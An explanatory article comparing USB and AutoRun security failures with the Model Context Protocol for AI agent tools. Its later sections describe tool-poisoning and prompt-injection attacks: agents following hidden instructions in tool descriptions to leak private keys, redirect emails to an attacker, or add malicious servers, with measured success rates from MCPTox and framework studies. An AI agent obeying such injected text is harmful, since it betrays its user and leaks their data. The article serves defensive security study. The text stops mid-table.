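# What peripheral device security failures teach about AI agent tool protocols

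## How computers attach devices and how AI agents attach tools

A peripheral is a device attached to a computer, such as a keyboard, a flash drive, a dock or a charger. Most peripherals now attach through the Universal Serial Bus (USB), a 1996 standard that lets a computer recognise and use a new device without setup by its owner. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing actions, and most useful actions need an outside tool, such as a calendar, a company database or a code repository. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, similarly lets an agent find and call these tools without anyone writing a special connection for each.

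Making devices easy to attach also made computers easier to attack, as peripheral makers slowly learned. A computer that accepts any device based on the device's own description will also accept a hostile one. Attackers exploited AutoRun (a Windows feature that started software from a newly inserted disc or drive), then USB itself, then the faster Thunderbolt connection, and manufacturers produced fixes of varying quality. MCP involves a comparable trade-off between convenience and security. The lessons from peripherals apply to it to the extent that attaching a tool resembles attaching a device.

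### Plugging in a USB device

When someone plugs in a USB device, the voltage on the data pins changes. The computer's USB host controller, the chip that runs the connection, uses that change to detect the device and its operating speed. *SoK*, a survey of USB attacks and defences by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, gives the order of the exchange that follows, called enumeration.

The computer first requests the device's descriptor, the data a USB device sends about itself, which includes its manufacturer, vendor number, product number and serial number. The controller then resets the device and assigns it an address for all later messages. Next, the computer requests the device's configurations and the interfaces within each. An interface is one function, such as sound output or key presses. For each interface, the operating system loads a driver, the code that operates that kind of hardware.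 The driver and the device then exchange data.

Most people never install a driver for a mouse because USB defines device classes, which are standard categories of function that a generic driver can serve. The Human Interface Device class covers keyboards and mice. The Mass Storage class defines how data moves between the computer and a drive. A manufacturer that builds to one of these classes can rely on a driver already in the operating system. Many manufacturers also go outside the classes and supply their own drivers.

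One device may combine several classes. Tian and colleagues give the example of a headset with four interfaces: a microphone, two speakers and a keyboard for the volume buttons. So it is ordinary for a USB device that doesn't look like a keyboard to contain one. The BadUSB attack exploited this by adding a keyboard interface to a flash drive.

Nothing in this exchange checks whether the descriptor is true. The descriptor determines which driver loads, so a newly attached device in effect picks the driver it will communicate with, as *How USB Does (and Doesn’t) Work* (Johnson, 2014) pointed out. Operating systems ship with drivers for a huge range of hardware, so the device can pick an old, badly maintained one.

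USB routes everything through the controller and a driver, and in the original design the host controller starts every transfer. Some other connections allow direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. One of these is Thunderbolt, which can share the USB-C socket. DMA makes fast docks and external graphics cards practical, but it can also give a hostile device direct access to the data in memory unless an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, blocks it.

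### Connecting a tool server

MCP has three parts. The host application is the program the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the AI agent. A tool server is a program that offers tools to the agent. A client is a component inside the host application that sits between the agent and a server. The host creates one client for each server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*.

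Servers can be local or remote, and the two kinds put quite different things at risk. A local server runs on the user's machine. The host application starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that every program has. Servers that give an agent access to files on the disk usually work this way. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web, typically with many users at once. The error-tracking company Sentry runs one. Attaching a local server means running somebody's code, usually with the user's permissions. A remote server runs no code on the user's machine, but its operator receives whatever the agent sends and can change the server at any time.

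The process starts when someone adds a server to the host application. The client may then send a discovery request, and the server returns the protocol versions it supports, its capabilities and its name. Next the client requests the list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and an input schema, which formally defines the parameters the tool accepts. In the documentation's example, a server offers a tool called `weather_current` and describes it in one line as getting the current weather for any location worldwide. The schema requires a location and allows a choice of units.

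The host application now merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and puts the tool descriptions in the context window, the text the model takes as input. An application with very many servers can load descriptions as needed. If the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model matches the request to a tool description and produces a call with the tool's name and the argument "San Francisco". The host application intercepts the call and routes it to the right server, which returns a line of text with the temperature and the wind. The host application adds that line to the conversation. The model continues with the result in its context window, and its next call may well go to a different server.

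The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically based on the conversation. The specification adds that a person should always be able to deny a call. In such documents "should" is a recommendation, and the host application decides whether and how to ask the person for approval.

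The context window is the weak point because the user's request, the descriptions from every server and the results of earlier calls all arrive there as text, and a language model cannot reliably tell which of it carries the user's authority. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Such text can come from a web page or an email. A tool server can also put it in a tool's description or results, which researchers call tool poisoning. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP's security, traces the problem to many implementations keeping context, metadata and instructions together without strong isolation. Attackers mostly look for code flaws in an ordinary programming interface, but with MCP they can also manipulate how the model interprets text.

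### The USB-C comparison and what the standards saved

The makers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) compare it to USB themselves. In the introduction to its documentation, they invite readers to "think of MCP like a USB-C port for AI applications", and Anthropic uses the same sentence on its developer site. The comparison is meant to help newcomers understand MCP, not to explain where the design came from. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, instead name the Language Server Protocol as its model. Code editors use that standard to communicate with the programs that analyse code in each programming language. The USB comparison is only about convenience, and Anthropic could have written it without studying USB's security history.

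MCP offers much the same convenience as USB. USB 1.0 was designed to replace many incompatible connectors and to simplify hardware design and software configuration. MCP addressed the equivalent problem in software. Before MCP, as Hou and colleagues describe, developers who wanted an AI application to use a service had to write custom authentication, data conversion and error handling for it. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins reduced this work, but plugins built for one company's platform did not run on another's. Anthropic complained in its MCP launch announcement that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

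In a keynote reported by the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, its co-creator David Soria Parra described people building the same integration M times for N proprietary interfaces. If each of 10 applications needs its own connection to each of 50 services, developers have to write 500 connections. With a shared standard, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations. Soria Parra argued that people adopted MCP because the alternative was miserable.

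That saving also makes the security problem hard to fix. A standard becomes more useful as more products from unfamiliar makers work with it on the first try, and any check that blocks such a product reduces the saving.

### How widely people use MCP

Adoption of MCP has been very fast. Developers build MCP servers and clients with software development kits (SDKs). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier. Of the 5 billion downloads since the launch, more than 4.5 billion came in the second year.

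Downloads overstate the number of people involved because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but figures for actual use also suggest wide adoption. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that the directory for its assistant Claude had over 950 servers, which millions of people used every day. Rival companies also support the standard. In December 2025, Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code alongside Claude as products that had adopted it.

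There are far more MCP servers than any company-reviewed directory lists. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which is updated monthly, reported 64,935 servers in the official registry on 15 November 2026. Three weeks later, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, which draws mostly on the same registry, listed 78,140. Install counts were available for only 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65 percent of all measured installs. Outsiders know little about tens of thousands of the others, including whether anyone uses them. Many peripherals also come from unknown makers, but those makers have to manufacture and ship a product, which server publishers do not.

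### What changed on 28 July 2026

Descriptions of MCP from before the summer of 2026 usually include a handshake that no longer exists. Under the previous revision, a client that wanted to call a tool on a remote server first had to exchange protocol versions and capabilities with it. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client had to include in every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both the handshake and the session. Each request must now carry the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and should also carry the client's identity. Servers must support a discovery request, but clients don't have to send it.

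The change was meant to make servers easier to scale. A popular remote server runs as many identical copies, and sessions either tied each client to one copy or required all the copies to share a session store. The release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project called the change one of the features developers had requested most, since any copy can now handle any request. Older clients and servers still use the handshake. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027.

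The revision also made several smaller changes. A server must now offer the same tool list on every connection, although the list may vary with the caller's credentials and change over time. Each list includes a hint about how long it stays fresh, which is five minutes in the documentation's example. A server can request something from the user only while it is handling a request from the client. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in its notice of the release candidate, this means a prompt can always be traced to something the user or the agent started. The revision also tightened the authorisation rules but did not change the free-text tool description.

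Removing the session moved some bookkeeping into the model's context window. A shopping server that used to track a customer's basket through the session now returns a basket identifier in a tool result, and the model passes it back with the next call. The maintainers prefer this because the model can combine such identifiers across tools. However, a value that the transport layer used to handle outside the context window now appears there alongside any untrusted text. Under the specification, servers that require a login should therefore check the caller's authorisation every time they receive an identifier.

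The new design also weakens the parallel with USB. During enumeration, an operating system can inspect a device before loading anything, but MCP's current protocol has no fixed point for such a check. A developer who wants the host application to inspect a server before first use must choose when to do so, perhaps when the user adds the server or when the first tool list arrives, and must also decide what the application does when a later list differs.

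### The steps compared

| Step | USB device | MCP tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Someone inserts a plug; the host controller detects a voltage change | Someone adds the server to a host application |
| Self-description | The device sends descriptors: vendor, product, interfaces and their classes | The server sends a tool list: names, free-text descriptions, input schemas |
| Addressing | The host controller assigns an address | The host application keeps one client per server and should add a server label to tool names that clash |
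| Selection | The operating system loads a driver that matches the descriptors | The model chooses a tool whose description seems to fit the task |
| Use | The driver and the device exchange data | The server returns a result, and the host application adds it to the context window |
| Later changes | A reset or a new insertion starts enumeration again | The server may change its list at any time; the client fetches the new one |

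The rows line up well enough to explain why people reach for the comparison. The trouble lies in what fills them.

Attaching a device usually takes physical presence. As late as 2014, the USB Implementers Forum, the industry body behind the standard, argued that an offender would need physical access to a USB device to corrupt it. Johnson answered that somebody must deliver the attack by hand, but it need not be the attacker, because people plug in drives they find. In a 2006 security test that Tian and colleagues cite, 75 percent of the drives scattered near a workplace were plugged into company computers within three days. Still, each drive cost money and reached only one building. An attacker can publish a tool server from anywhere, and a single change to a remote server reaches everyone who has connected it. Sometimes the user doesn't have to do anything. Anthropic, for example, lets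 an administrator authorise a server once for a whole organisation, and employees then find it connected at their first login.

USB also has a fixed set of device classes, while MCP servers describe their tools in free text. USB classes are crude and a device can misreport its own, but an administrator can still write a rule that permits storage and refuses keyboards. MCP has no such list of categories. A tool's input schema restricts the form of its input (a location must be a string, for instance) but not what the tool does with it. The closest equivalent to a class is an annotation, an optional property that a server can attach to describe a tool's behaviour. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so they are of little help in checking untrusted servers.

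A driver acts on a device's description by following fixed instructions, whatever the device's maker intended. When it fails, the cause is a bug that someone can find and repair. In March 2013 Microsoft patched three flaws in the Windows USB software that gave an attacker full control of the machine, and Johnson thought they probably arose where the software interpreted malformed descriptors. A poisoned tool description can satisfy every rule of the protocol and still mislead a model, because the model's response depends on the wording and on everything else in the context window. No patch to the software that reads the message will catch it. The amount of such text is also growing. Since the autumn of 2026 servers can send Claude "skills", which are packages of instructions for a kind of task, alongside their tools. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*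 (2026) describes this feature as a public beta. A model does have one advantage over a keyboard driver, which passes on every keystroke it receives. The model can sometimes recognise a suspicious instruction and decline to follow it, though not reliably enough to guarantee protection.

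## Software that runs as soon as something is attached

The simplest attack through a peripheral only needs the computer to run a program from the device automatically, as Windows did with AutoRun. Randy Abrams, a former Microsoft security technician, told Dark Reading (2009) that AutoRun was a convenience for people who did not know how to install software. Microsoft later extended it from discs to USB drives and other external media.

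A related feature, AutoPlay, opens a menu in which the user chooses what to do with a new disc or drive, such as play its music or open its folder. Both features read autorun.inf, a text file on the disc or drive. As Microsoft explained in *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009), this file can add commands to the AutoPlay menu, and many companies used it to launch their installers. So whoever wrote the files on a drive also wrote part of the menu Windows displayed. This did little harm while the media were factory-pressed CDs. But any computer can write to a flash drive, and an infected computer can put its own autorun.inf on every drive plugged into it.

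In January 2009, US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, wrote in *Microsoft Windows Does Not Disable AutoRun Properly* that code on a device could run when the device was connected, with no further action by the user. It could also run when the user clicked the drive's icon to see its contents or picked an entry from the AutoPlay menu.

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that appeared in late 2008, installed itself without any action by the user when Windows ran the drive's program on connection. If Windows showed the menu instead, the menu included an entry Conficker had added that looked like the ordinary option to open the folder and view the files, and a user who chose it installed the worm. Dark Reading reported that, by Microsoft's count, 17.7 percent of infections in the second half of 2008 came from malware that could spread through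 AutoRun. Much of that malware could also spread in other ways, so the figure is an upper limit on the share of infections AutoRun itself caused.

### How Microsoft withdrew the feature

Windows already had two settings for turning AutoRun off, but US-CERT found that neither fully worked. One did not stop a newly connected device from running code. Microsoft's documentation said the other disabled AutoPlay on all types of drives, but Windows could still run a program when the user clicked the drive's icon. US-CERT published a workaround that made Windows ignore autorun.inf files. Five weeks later it added details of a Microsoft update that made the second setting work as documented, and in its tests the update was as effective as the workaround. AutoRun still stayed on unless an administrator turned it off.

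On 28 April 2009, Microsoft announced that AutoPlay in Windows 7 would no longer offer to run AutoRun programs from USB drives. It also reworded the menu to make clear when a program would run from external media. Microsoft said it made these changes because malware abusing the feature had increased since the start of that year, and it named Conficker as the best-known example.

Windows 7 was not yet on sale, so this protected almost nobody at first. On 25 August 2009 Microsoft released the same change for Windows XP, Windows Vista and two server versions, but users had to find and install the update themselves. Microsoft did not distribute it widely until February 2011. According to Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011), Microsoft first offered the update as an option and later made it install automatically.

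The change caused modest inconvenience. Some USB drives came with software that relied on AutoRun, and their owners now had to start the installer by hand. Microsoft published a tool to restore the old behaviour. Even so, nearly two years passed between the Windows 7 announcement and the wide release, and malware had been abusing the feature for more than a decade. Jerry Bryant of Microsoft's security response team told The Register that the company had waited until the industry agreed it was time (*Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets*). Other companies had built products around the feature, and Microsoft was reluctant to break them.

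### What the infection figures compare

In June 2011, Microsoft reported that its antimalware programs had recorded 1.3 million fewer infections on XP and Vista in the three months after the February change than in the three months before. Microsoft's *Autorun-related malware declines and the June 2011 security bulletin release* (2011) also gave infection rates, in infections per computer scanned. News reports mixed these rates with a second set of percentages with a different starting point. The 82 percent in Computerworld's headline comes from the second set and applies to a single version of Vista.

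| Windows version | Fall in infection rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| XP | 59 percent | 2010 |
| Vista | 74 percent | 2010 |
| XP Service Pack 3 | 62 percent | January 2011 |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | 68 percent | January 2011 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | 82 percent | January 2011 |

Part of the fall could have had causes other than the update. Infections peaked at about 1.8 million in June 2010, eight months before the wide release, and had fallen to a little over 400,000 by May 2011. The tool Microsoft used to count infections also deletes the malware it finds, so each round of scans should have left fewer infected machines to spread it. People were also cleaning up machines after the publicity about Conficker.

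Together, the two sets of percentages give a rough idea of the rate just before the update. XP's rate in May 2011 was 41 percent of its 2010 level. For Service Pack 3, the only version of XP that Microsoft still supported, it was 38 percent of the January level. If those two groups are close to the same machines, the January rate was slightly above that of 2010. In that case, the rate had not been falling steadily, and most of the drop came after January. Holly Stewart of Microsoft's malware research group, quoted in Softpedia (2011), also dated the decline to the update's release.

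Microsoft had not expected attempted infections to fall on computers whose antivirus software was already blocking this malware, but Stewart reported that they fell immediately. Those computers had gained little from the update directly, so the most likely explanation is that fewer infected machines were writing to the drives people carried between computers. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude every other cause, but the update probably accounts for most of the fall since January.

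Disabling AutoRun did not get rid of the malware. Some of the same programs also spread by copying themselves over shared network folders, guessing passwords or exploiting old flaws, according to eWeek's *Autorun Malware Declined Since Update* (2011). Pierre-Marc Bureau of the antivirus company ESET had warned in 2009 that, for this reason, disabling AutoRun would not solve the Conficker problem.

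### Discs, Stuxnet and a gaming mouse

Microsoft left AutoRun on for CDs and DVDs because a worm spreads by writing itself to whatever someone inserts, and it generally can't write to a finished disc. Consistent with this reasoning, eWeek knew of no malware in 2011 that used AutoRun on discs. When Microsoft announced the change, it acknowledged that the exception left a gap. Some flash drives present themselves as CD drives, and Windows still applies AutoRun to them because the fix relied on devices to report their own type correctly.

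Other attacks did not need AutoRun. An early version of Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, carried an autorun.inf file, and Computerworld listed Stuxnet among the attacks that used AutoRun. But the version that became known in 2010 exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut files. To draw the icon of a specially made shortcut, Windows loaded code from the drive, so the worm ran as soon as someone opened the folder, even with AutoRun turned off. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2010, and could do so without a long negotiation because nobody's product depended on it.

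A 2021 case shows automatic execution returning by another route. When someone plugged in a mouse made by Razer, a gaming hardware company, Windows Update downloaded Razer's installer and ran it as SYSTEM, an account with nearly unlimited rights on a Windows machine. A researcher known as jonhat found that a person at the keyboard could use the installer's window to start other programs with the same rights (Sophos, 2021). Schneier (2021), in *Interesting Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, noted that the attack required physical access and a Razer device, but that a $20 mouse was enough to become an administrator. Razer's software was on more than 100 million PCs, according to a company figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *Bug in Razer Software Enables Admin Privileges in Windows 10*. Razer acknowledged that in "a very specific use case" the software gave users broader access than it should.

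The mouse only identified itself, and Windows fetched the software from Microsoft's update service rather than running a program stored on the mouse. A check on where the program came from would therefore have passed. The problem was that the program started with SYSTEM rights. Installing a driver may well require those rights, but showing a window that any user can click in does not.

### A local tool server has to run

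Microsoft could remove AutoRun from USB drives because a drive is still useful without it. The owner can open the files and start the installer by hand. A local tool server, however, is a program and offers nothing until it runs. To start it, the host application passes a command from the server's configuration to the operating system. The server then runs with the user's rights, so it can read the user's files and use any stored passwords and keys that the user can access.

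The *Security Policy* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the maintainers don't treat that code execution as a flaw in MCP. They add that the local connection "is not a sandbox", meaning that it does nothing to confine the server. Anyone who wants a server to run with fewer rights has to arrange that separately.

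In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that this design is itself a vulnerability. It traced the problem to MCP's official SDKs, which accept a command and run it without checking that it starts a tool server. OX Security explained in a technical follow-up that the SDK returns an error if no server starts, but by then the command has already run.

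The risk depends on who can write the command. A person who adds a server on their own laptop could have run the same command anyway. But many AI products are websites where customers add servers through a form, and the command runs on the company's computer. In LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows, a stranger could run commands this way without logging in, and OX found more than 915 copies open to the internet. Letta AI's website offered only remote servers, but its software accepted a local one if someone altered the request on its way from the browser. OX used this method to run commands on the company's live systems.

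Coding assistants can edit files on the user's machine, including the file that lists their own tool servers. In the editor Windsurf, hostile text on a web page could lead the model to add a local server to that file, and the server's command ran immediately with no further action by the user. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* reports similar weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but each required at least one action by the user, who might approve the edit without knowing what it contained. The makers of these four tools did not count that as a vulnerability.

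OX's strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms, made more than 30 reports to vendors and maintainers, and obtained at least ten entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It also got a malicious trial server accepted by 9 of the 11 registries it tried. The headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are much weaker evidence of the danger, because a copy of the SDK becomes exploitable only where a product lets untrusted input reach the command. Cantina, another security company, likewise said the danger arises when a model, a user's input or a writable configuration file can influence what runs.

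OX asked Anthropic to change the SDKs. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers were responsible for checking what they pass in. The security company ARMO accepted that the research was real but objected to singling out MCP, because code editors, package installers and version-control tools have long run commands from files in a project folder. That objection is fair for a developer's own machine, where one more such file changes little, but weak for a website that runs strangers' commands on its own servers.

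The changes OX proposed would help some of these products more than others. One was to have developers fix a list of permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. This could work for a website that supports a dozen known servers, but not for someone adding a new server to their own machine. The list also has to specify complete commands. The AI workflow tool Flowise had allowed only certain programs, but OX found that one of them would run any other command it received as an argument. OX also proposed a setting that developers must switch on before arbitrary commands will run. This would alert them to the danger but would not stop anyone who switched it on.

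### Adding a server, starting it and choosing its rights

The AutoRun fix applies only partly to agent tool protocols. Microsoft turned off automatic execution by default without requiring users to do anything, and infections fell even though most people never knew about the change. Nobody can do the same for a local tool server, but a host application can treat adding the server, starting it and granting it rights as separate decisions. Many products currently combine them in one click.

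MCP's rules concentrate on the first of these. Some host applications let a user install a local server by clicking a link, and an attacker can put any command behind such a link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring the application to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for explicit approval before running it. The maintainers adopted the proposal. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had such dialogs.

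This improves on the AutoPlay menu in one way, because MCP's dialog must display the command that will actually run, whereas Conficker could write its own reassuring menu entry. But a typical command only names a package to download and start, so users learn little about what the package does. Delimarsky conceded that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning and that attackers may disguise them. The rule also covers only new one-click installations, so it would not have applied when Windsurf's model edited the configuration file. To prevent that kind of attack, the host application must either deny the model access to the file or treat any change to it as a new installation.

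An application could also leave new servers switched off until the user enables them or a task first needs one. Windsurf ran a new entry as soon as it appeared in the file, which left no time for anyone to notice it. The delay has little downside, but it protects only if a person or a program examines the server in the meantime.

Limiting the rights a server starts with offers the most room for improvement, because the limits still help after the user has made a mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal access to files and the network, and letting the user grant more when a server needs it. Unlike the consent dialog, sandboxing is only a recommendation. The US National Security Agency gave similar advice in its MCP guidance of May 2026, and also told organisations to prefer a local server for private data. These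 recommendations are compatible, since a well-confined local server keeps the data from an outside operator and can't reach the rest of the machine.

Microsoft is building this separation into Windows. In a preview version, tool servers that an app registers with Windows run by default under a separate account, without direct access to the user's files, credentials or open programs. A server can request access to particular folders, and the user decides whether to allow it. But the permission applies to the whole host application, so every other server the application uses gets access to the same folders. Developers also have to package their servers in a particular Windows format. Servers in the MCP bundle format, which is designed for easy installation, can't run under the separate account. To use a bundle through the Windows registry of servers, the user has to turn on a setting that reduces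 the protections.

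## Devices and tools that describe themselves

Withdrawing AutoRun stopped Windows from automatically running programs stored on a flash drive, but a flash drive can still register as a keyboard. The computer then treats the drive's keystrokes as the user's own, so the drive can open a program and type commands into it.

Accepting any keyboard at once is practical because an owner who replaces a broken one needs the new one to work before logging in or answering a question about it. The computer also has nothing to check the device's descriptor against. Tian, Bates and Butler argued in *Defending Against Malicious USB Firmware with GoodUSB* (2015) that each driver is in effect a privilege. Loading the keyboard driver lets a device type anything, and USB has no step at which the computer decides whether that device should have that power.

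### Extra functions and rewritable firmware

An operating system can't simply refuse devices with unexpected functions, because ordinary products have them. A headset may have a keyboard interface for its volume buttons, and some security keys combine a smart card with a keyboard. A phone that normally offers storage adds a network adapter when its owner turns on tethering. Users can't tell how many interfaces a device has by looking at it.

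In 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of the security company SRLabs showed that an attacker could add such a function to a device somebody had already bought, an attack they called BadUSB. A USB device's controller chip runs firmware, a small program that determines how the device responds. According to SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users*, very common controller chips, including those in flash drives, had no protection against reprogramming. A reprogrammed drive could register as a keyboard and issue commands with the logged-in user's rights. It could also pose as a network adapter and redirect the computer's traffic, or start a small virus before the operating system loaded.

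Antivirus programs were little help because they scan the files on a drive but can't read its firmware. Odd behaviour is also hard to detect, because the computer can't distinguish a drive that suddenly adds a keyboard from a person plugging one in. Reinstalling the operating system removes most malware, but it leaves the firmware of attached devices untouched, and the drive that holds the installer may also be infected. SRLabs withheld its modified firmware, but two other researchers, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson, soon worked out how to do the same thing and published their code, as Portcullis Labs noted.

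### Checking a device against what people expect

GoodUSB, the defence that Tian, Bates and Butler built for Linux, relies on what the owner believes a device to be, which a hostile device can't rewrite. When someone plugs in a new device, they say what it is in a dialog before any driver loads. Each answer permits a fixed set of interfaces. A device identified as a flash drive can offer storage but not a keyboard, and one identified as a charger can offer nothing. A headset can have its keyboard interface, but only through a special driver that passes on just the volume up, volume down and mute keys.

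The team tested GoodUSB with a Rubber Ducky, a commercial attack tool that looks like a flash drive and types a stored script. After they registered it as storage, the typing failed but the device still worked as a drive. The checks added about seven milliseconds, or 5.2 percent, to enumeration.

GoodUSB's design left gaps that better code would not have closed. If a hostile device really is a keyboard, the user will truthfully say so and the device gets the full keyboard driver. For most types of device, GoodUSB also had to allow vendor-specific interfaces, which follow no standard class, because many products stop working without them. Phones rely on these interfaces, and GoodUSB can't tell in advance what a phone will do with one. The team also didn't test whether people answer the dialog correctly. They assumed the users would be trained employees, and acknowledged that the security pictures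 they used to help people recognise a familiar device had been of limited use on banking websites.

A year later, *Making USB Great Again with USBFILTER* (Tian, Scaife and colleagues, 2016) introduced a USB firewall that relies on an administrator's rules instead of the user's answer. USBFILTER checks each packet the computer is about to send to a device against rules that can specify the device, its physical port or the program involved. In one test, the rules accepted the existing keyboard and mouse at their own ports and blocked every other input device, so a Rubber Ducky did nothing. Other rules let only Skype use a webcam, or disabled a headset's microphone while its speakers kept working. Each check took a few millionths of a second, but throughput to a flash drive fell by 18 percent in the test with the largest files.

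USBFILTER did not examine what devices sent back, for performance reasons, so an approved keyboard could still type anything. Writing its rules required some knowledge of USB, and by default it allowed any traffic that no rule covered. In their later survey, Tian and colleagues found that USB defences were fragmented and not widely adopted.

Still, both systems stopped the classic BadUSB attack because the drive had to register as a keyboard to type, and it did so with a standard code that the computer could read before loading the driver.

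### Tool poisoning

The model reads all the text that a server supplies, from a tool's name to its annotations and the parameter descriptions in its input schema, so a poisoned tool doesn't have to register for anything extra. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol validates none of the free text in descriptions and schemas. An attacker can therefore try to influence the model while it plans, fills in the values for a call, or reads the result.

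Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning". The company connected the code editor Cursor to a server whose only tool was described as adding two numbers. The description also contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along in a spare parameter. Cursor's agent followed them, sending the server the user's private login keys and a configuration file of a kind that often holds passwords for other servers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full input, so the user would have thought they were approving simple addition.

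A second experiment added a trusted server that could send email. The description of the attacker's addition tool contained false rules for using the email tool, and the agent sent every message to the attacker even though the user had named someone else. The agent never had to call the addition tool. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented that month that language models will trust anything that can send them "convincing sounding tokens".

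Invariant Labs had shown that the attack could work on one product. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, measured how often it succeeded. They placed poisoned tools alongside the genuine tools of 45 real servers and ran 1,348 test cases on 20 model configurations. The attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, averaged 36.5 percent and reached 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful attacks changed one value in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Even the model that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in under 3 percent of cases.

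The position of the text greatly affected whether an attack worked. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions that an older benchmark had delivered in tool results and moved them into tool descriptions. The instructions' success rate against one model fell to 0.1 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for instructions written for descriptions. They suspect that a model gives more weight to a tool result because it is the most recent text in the context window, while a description is one of many.

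They also concluded that more capable models are often easier to poison because they follow instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks for every size of Qwen3 model they tested, in one case from 23.7 to 58.5 percent. But larger models were not consistently easier to poison, and later results suggest that some of the strongest models are harder to poison.

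### Running the calls

MCPTox recorded the call a model produced but did not check whether it caused any harm. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) checked for harm in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, which they published in November after running the tests from 22 to 24 July. They also examined whether agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, add any protection of their own.

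In each run, the agent connected to a legitimate server, with tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned text. A shared folder contained a planted secret, and a separate web server played the attacker's server and logged every request it received. The agent then received a harmless task. Testing every combination of 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios took 9,720 runs. One of the 12 was a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface directly, without a framework.

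About 500 runs ended in errors or could not take place. In the remaining 9,215, the attack succeeded 2,113 times, a rate of 22.9 percent. A second complete set of runs gave almost the same overall rate. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and sorted the successful attacks by how much harm they could prove.

| What the evidence showed | Runs | Share of successful attacks | Share of all valid runs |
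|---|---|---|---|
| The planted secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1 percent | 2.8 percent |
| The agent contacted that web server, but without the secret | 487 | 23.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| The agent issued a harmful call, but no request reached the web server | 1,371 | 64.9 percent | 14.9 percent |

In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and returned a placeholder instead of making a web request. In a real attack, the server's operator would have received everything in the call. Some of these runs would have been real leaks, but the published figures don't show how many of the calls contained the secret. In another 290 runs, the agent read a planted file without sending it anywhere, and in the remaining 14 it used a tool it had been told not to use. So 22.9 percent is a fair estimate of how often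 agents obeyed the attacker in this test, while proven thefts come to 2.8 percent.

### Why two frameworks did better

Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. The baseline was one of the nine, at 25.3 percent, so the other eight protected their agents about as well as having no framework. A review of the code found that this was because none of them inspected tool descriptions before passing them to the model. The averages hide some variation, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by 36.5 percentage points between the best and worst of these nine.

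Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded less often, in 16.6 percent of runs, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs ended before any input reached the model. Excluding those runs, 123 of 492 attacks succeeded, or 25 percent, which is in line with the rest.

Other frameworks may have similar protection that the study could not detect. Five of them would have failed or dropped one of the tools when two tools had the same name, so the researchers wrote test code that merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious version.

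AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 percent, and none of its requests reached the attacker's web server. The models still issued harmful calls, but the part of AG2 that executes calls rarely completed the outgoing request. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore warn against choosing AG2 for its security, since a different way of executing calls would let the harmful ones through. The highest rate was 34.4 percent, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code. The researchers think this bypasses safety training that models received on more conventional tool definitions.

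### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework.

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
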